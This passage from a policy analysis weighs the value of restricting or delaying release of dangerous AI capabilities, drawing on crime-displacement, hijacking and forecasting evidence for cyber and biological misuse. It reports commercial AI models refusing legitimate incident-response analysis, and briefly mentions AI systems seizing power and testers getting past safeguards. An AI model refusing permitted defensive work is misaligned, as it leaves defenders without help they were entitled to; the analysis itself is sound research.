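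The crime that moved was mainly property crime. Blattman and colleagues suggest in a working paper that people with a lasting motive are more likely to go elsewhere than people acting in anger. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly says that career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to move than opportunists. A 2019 version of *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* reported suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicides and rapes across the city. The published abstract omits this claim, so it deserves little weight.

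These reviews contain the least evidence on the kind of displacement that matters most for delay, which is committing the same crime at another time. Only 31 of the 572 tests in Guerette and Bowers's review looked for it, and 11 of those (36%) found it, the highest rate for any type. With so few tests, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. CREST reports that this displacement typically occurred when offenders thought extra patrols were temporary, so some people will wait if they know when a barrier will end.

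### From individuals to organised groups

Clarke and Mayhew took the British gas case as evidence that blocking an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts, but deep intent can also be brief. An intense suicidal crisis may pass within hours, while a weapons programme can continue for decades even when many of its staff are barely interested. During a five-day wait, nearly all intent with a half-life of one day would fade, but only 0.06% would fade if the half-life were 15 years, the earlier guess for governments.

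Groups can also get round a barrier in ways that a person in crisis cannot. They can replace a member who loses interest, give one specialist the job of getting through, and reuse whatever that specialist learns. Groups have their own weaknesses, such as the mismanagement seen in the Libyan and Iraqi weapons programmes, but these differ from the weaknesses that make a short wait effective against an individual.

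Airport security allows a rough comparison between individuals and organised groups. In 1973 American airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) covers hijackings worldwide up to 1985. After the 1973 measures, the rate of non-terrorist attempts was about 63% lower than the paper's model would predict without them, but terrorist attempts did not fall significantly. The paper concludes that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists.

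Dugan and colleagues' figures don't support such a sharp contrast between terrorists and other hijackers. The estimate for terrorists is a 47% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The interval is wide because the sample included only 123 terrorist hijackings, compared with 700 others. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, which they partly acknowledge by calling the support for it weak.

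Some evidence also suggests that terrorists changed tactics. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention measures, describes a review of five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about six per period, while other terrorist events, such as bombings and assassinations, rose by nearly seven. The combined change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, and other attacks may have risen for reasons unrelated to airports.

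Later research doesn't settle the matter. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) followed terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced, and found both switching and wider reductions in attacks. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reports a study which found that tighter US security after September 2001 did not push attacks onto American targets abroad. Organised groups don't always switch, but the evidence is far too thin to assume that they switch as rarely as people stopped at a bridge.

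One lesson from the suicide and gun evidence probably carries over. Many attempts at harm come from people who won't persist for long, so a small obstacle can prevent many of them. Some would-be gun buyers gave up when they faced a delay, and most hijackers before 1986 were not terrorists. Something similar may be true of governments, since Miller found that the threat of American sanctions deterred some of them from starting a nuclear programme but rarely stopped those already committed.

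### When the few who remain do most of the damage

A barrier that prevents most attempts helps much less if the people who persist are also the most dangerous. The Japanese data on suicide attempts showed a mild version of this pattern: people who had planned for longer were more likely to die. Terrorist hijackers had about 3.6 times the odds of success of other hijackers, where success meant reaching their destination without immediate arrest or death.

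Suppose 1,000 people attempt some kind of harm in a year. Of these, 950 are casual and would do one unit of damage each, while 50 are persistent and would do 100 units each. A small obstacle stops 90% of the casual group and none of the persistent group. Attempts fall by 86%, but total damage falls by only 14%, from 5,950 units to 5,095.

The obstacle can still help indirectly, by making the persistent people easier to find. Suppose investigators can look into 100 attempts a year, chosen at random, and stop each one before it does damage. Without the obstacle, they catch 10% of the persistent group. With it, only 145 attempts remain, so they catch 69%. When investigators are at work, the obstacle therefore cuts the damage that gets past them by about 70%, compared with 14% when there are no investigators. Real investigators would gain less, because they can already pick out some serious cases,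 and the persistent people may be better at hiding.

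## Putting a value on a partial AI safeguard

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, it gave access to only a small number of approved customers because of the damage attackers could do with the model, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. Other developers will probably catch up within months. To judge whether such a restriction is worth having, someone has to estimate how much harm those months prevent and what they cost. The estimate takes five steps:

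1. Name the capability and the people or groups who might misuse it.
2. Estimate how many of them the safeguard slows, and for how long.
3. Estimate how long they will go on wanting to do harm.
4. List the defensive work that the delay makes possible and that would not happen otherwise.
5. Subtract the costs.

The capability has to be specific, because a rival model may be as good at finding software flaws but much worse at breaking into a network by itself. A restriction could then delay one kind of attack and not the other. The second step also needs a separate answer for each group. Commey points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that a state agency may be able to steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, while people with fewer resources often can't. For safeguards on a hosted model, the uplift model from Clymer and colleagues can be used to estimate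 harm from the hours testers spend.

Nobody has good figures for the third step, so it's best to use a wide range. If intent has a half-life of 42 days, only 5% of people would still be trying after a six-month delay, compared with 98% if the half-life is 15 years. If the safeguard looks worthwhile at only one end of that range, testing the safeguard further won't settle the question.

Benefits and costs also need a common unit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out a procedure for estimating the probability and damage of cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found the evidence on biological risks too limited to support a numerical threshold. A rough calculation can still show which assumptions matter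 most.

### Defences that can use the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to reduce the harm from an AI capability after it has spread. Avoidance makes harmful use harder, riskier or more expensive, for instance by catching and prosecuting attackers. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. If someone attacks a power grid, patching its software is defence, while backup generators at hospitals and drills for restarting the grid are remedies.

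These effects multiply. If better defence stops 20% of attacks and better remedies cut the damage from the rest by 25%, the remaining harm is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the original, a fall of 40%. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give society time to improve its defences and remedies, then measuring whether each defence helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested, although some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature.

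Defenders also have to finish in time. Commey gives the chance that they put protection in place before attackers get a comparable model and before the restriction ends:

chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)W))

W is the length of the restriction in years. μ is 1 divided by the average number of years defenders need, and λ is 1 divided by the average number of years attackers need to find a substitute. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a one-year restriction has an 11% chance of working, and making it permanent would hardly raise that. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, a six-month restriction has a 60% chance of working.

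The formula unrealistically treats each attacker's search as independent of the others', when one open-weight release can give them all a substitute on the same day. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this had happened about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Defenders need much more time for some threats than for others. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think a few weeks may have been enough for the companies that control important software. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer, so governments would have to start on them before a dangerous model exists.

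### Frequent attacks

Suppose attackers with a new AI capability would carry out 10 attacks a year, each doing one unit of harm. A six-month delay avoids 5 units. If defenders use the delay to fix 40% of the flaws that attackers would have used over the following two years, the fixes avoid another 8 units. If defenders fix only 5%, the fixes avoid 1 more unit.

Now suppose the delay costs legitimate users the equivalent of 7 units.

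| Flaws fixed because of the delay | Harm avoided during the delay | Harm avoided afterwards | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 40% | 5 | 8 | +6 |

If defenders fix 10% of the flaws, the delay breaks even. A fix counts only once it has reached users, as the Firefox tests in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed.

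Several things could reduce these benefits. If 30% of the attacks would come from people who already have another model, the delay itself avoids 3.5 units instead of 5. If attackers later carry out half of the attacks they missed during the delay, it avoids 2.5. If defenders would have fixed 25% of the flaws without any delay, the delay adds only the other 15%, worth 3 units instead of 8. Unlike the delay itself, though, fixes also protect against attackers whom the restriction never slowed.

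*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same choice as a mathematical game in which a developer decides how long to let defenders use a new model before releasing it to everyone. Defenders have to find a flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and build an attack. When both sides moved from an older model to Mythos Preview at the same time, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. When defenders had a 24-week head start, attacks were about a fifth less frequent than with immediate public release.

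Those 24 weeks aren't a recommendation for real releases. The researchers had an AI model play five security experts to estimate how quickly attackers and defenders work, and they chose a penalty for delay at which neither immediate release nor permanent secrecy was best. They also assumed that the attacker couldn't get a comparable model elsewhere during the head start. The more general result, that defenders gain from being ahead of attackers but gain little when both sides improve together, is plausible.

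### A rare catastrophe

A company can often recover from a cyberattack and block the next one, but a single engineered disease could kill millions of people. For harms like that, the aim is to reduce the chance that anyone ever succeeds.

Suppose that once a capability is available, the risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year. The table shows the risk over ten years.

| What happens | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
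| No delay and no new defences | 18.3% |
| One-year delay, no new defences | 16.6% |
| No delay, but defences halve the yearly risk after the first year | 10.5% |
| One-year delay, and defences halve the yearly risk by the time it ends | 8.6% |

Delay alone only postpones a permanent risk. Over a century, the one-year delay would lower the total risk from 86.7% to 86.5%. A year without a catastrophe is still worth having, but nearly all the lasting benefit comes from the defences.

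The value of the delay depends on whether governments would have built the defences without it. If they could halve the risk only because of the delay, it lowers the ten-year risk by nearly 10 percentage points. If they would have built the same defences in that year anyway, it lowers the risk by less than 2 points.

The most capable groups matter more here than they do for frequent, minor attacks. Suppose amateurs account for 0.5 percentage points of the 2% yearly risk and a few skilled groups account for the other 1.5. A safeguard that permanently stopped every amateur but none of the skilled groups would lower the ten-year risk from 18.3% to 14.0%. That could make it well worth having, but counting blocked attempts would overstate its benefit, as in the earlier example of casual and persistent attackers.

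Forecasters put the real yearly risk from biology below 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts on the chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if two sets of safeguards were also in place: closed model weights with protection against jailbreaks, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If those last two yearly risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 11.8% without the safeguards and 3.9% with them.

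These estimates can't show how much the AI safeguards would achieve alone, because the 0.4% figure is based on having both measures in place. The screening would also keep working after someone got past the AI safeguards.

Individual forecasts vary widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 forecasters estimated the risk of a similar outbreak, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Across that range, a one-year delay with no new defences would lower the ten-year risk by 0.005 to 0.9 percentage points.

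Better evidence narrowed the range somewhat. The forecasters were shown the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group finished the three main tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, so the models gave no measurable help. After seeing these results, the forecasters lowered their median forecast of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Current models are much more capable than those in the trial. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

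### False reassurance and other costs

A safeguard can do harm if people trust it too much. In the catastrophe example, a government that relied on the one-year delay and built no defences would face a ten-year risk of 16.6%. If the same government had no delay and therefore built defences that halved the yearly risk, its ten-year risk would be 10.5%.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a version of this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think restrictions on access can gain a few months at most, and that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo the restrictions. The damage would then be greater in a country that had neglected its other defences. They would rather put the effort into those defences, which help wherever an attack comes from, but they admit that the US government is bad at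 the coordinated work this requires. That also weakens the case for delay, since a government that can't organise defences won't make much use of extra time.

Restrictions don't always make people complacent. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure, and officials began to take AI risks more seriously. To guard against false reassurance, Commey suggests tying a restricted release to milestones, such as how many patches defenders have tested and how many systems they have protected. These milestones would let everyone see whether the delay was being wasted.

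Safeguards also block useful work. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder terrorists, but it would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease. This loss can easily exceed the benefit when millions of people use a model well and very few would misuse it. A safeguard that affects only a narrow set of requests blocks much less useful work than withholding the whole model, so developers should value narrow safeguards and withholding separately.

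Safeguards also block some defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, it first asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey reports that the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the company had to use an open-weight model that it ran itself. Organisations that respond to attacks could arrange emergency access in advance or keep a private model ready.

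More generally, restriction backfires on this measure if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, because attackers then have the capability for longer. It can help when defenders are faster, as in one of Commey's examples, where defenders would need eight months on average to find a substitute and attackers would need five years. At a one-year horizon, immediate release would then add 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

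### Whether delay can raise later risk

*Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, mid-2026) argues that holding back a finished model from the public can make the world less safe if its developer keeps using it to build better ones. The essay is mainly about AI systems or small groups seizing power, but it also covers misuse. It concludes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years, and is probably harmful after that.

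One reason is that people learn about a model's risks by using it. If the public gets a slightly better model every few months, schools, hospitals and police forces can adjust to each one. If a developer withholds several generations and then releases the latest, or someone steals it, these institutions face a much larger jump with less experience, and fewer defenders will have practised with such models.

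As with the strikes on Iran, a small rise in later risk could cancel the benefit of delay. In the catastrophe example, a one-year delay does more harm than good over ten years if it raises the later yearly risk from 2% to more than about 2.2%. Over three years, the threshold is about 3%.

The essay does not measure the effect, and its author calls the conclusion tentative. The author also concedes that a permanent gap between private and public models might be the best protection against misuse for some years, if developers had the discipline to maintain it. The argument seems strongest when a developer withholds a model for a long time and shares little about it. It is weaker when the delay is short, many defenders use the model, and the developer publishes what the model can do. The author doubts that such limited access captures most of the benefits of public release, but it may capture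 a large part of them for software repair, because a few organisations maintain programs that millions of people use.

Commey also found no single best policy when comparing permanent restriction, a head start for defenders, and open release with and without safeguards. Each was best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of cases when the assumptions varied over a narrow range and in 32% when they varied over a wide one.

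### What developers and governments should record

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long capable attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Without records of these, no one can tell afterwards whether a head start protected anybody. The table lists what would help most.

| Who | What to record | What it helps to estimate |
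|---|---|---|
| Developers | Before release, a forecast of when each group will get a comparable model, and later the actual date | Length of delay |
| Developers | How long testers and real attackers take to get past safeguards, and which groups never face them | Length of delay, leak share |
| Developers | Legitimate requests blocked, and the time needed to get an exemption | Costs |
| Software makers | When they learned of each flaw, fixed it, and got the fix to most users | Defensive work |
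| Governments | Attacks, the AI model used if known, and whether a fix already existed | Harm |
| Governments | Share of DNA orders screened, equipment in stock, and time taken to detect outbreaks | Readiness for a catastrophe |

Governments need the last row because they can't judge protection against a rare catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens. With a 2% yearly risk, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 82% with no protection and 91% with the one-year delay and halved risk. A safe decade would therefore be very weak evidence that the measures worked. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring resilience by first defining the outcome a society wants to protect and the capacities that affect it, then choosing how to measure them.

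Some of these records, especially lists of unfixed flaws, would help attackers. Developers could give the details to a government testing body and publish only totals.

Even complete records wouldn't show what defenders would have done without the delay. Developers could find out by choosing some of their early users at random. If 400 qualified organisations apply for early access to a model and the developer can admit only 200 at first, it could draw lots and admit the rest two months later. Researchers could compare how many flaws each group had fixed before the second group got access. Fixes in shared software would protect both groups, so the comparison should count only flaws in each organisation's own code.
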